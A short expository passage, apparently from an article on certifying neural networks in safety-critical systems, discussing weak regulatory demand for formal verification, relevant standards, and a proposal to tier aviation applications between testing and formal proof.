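Strong circumstantial evidence suggests that weak regulatory demand contributes to the gap. A company gains little from an expensive proof if no finished standard specifies what credit the proof will earn. Outside aviation, IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, does not cover neural networks, but ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles, recommends formal methods for high-risk systems.

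Even a finished aviation standard may not create much demand for verifiers. Cofer proposes to begin with two groups of applications. For those where a failure has minor consequences, black-box testing would largely suffice. For simple networks in critical roles, developers would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour, but could use formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense testing. Dense testing may be cheaper than qualifying a verifier if the network has only a handful of inputs. It is impossible with hundreds of inputs, and a proof over the whole operating range is then usually beyond today's tools as well.
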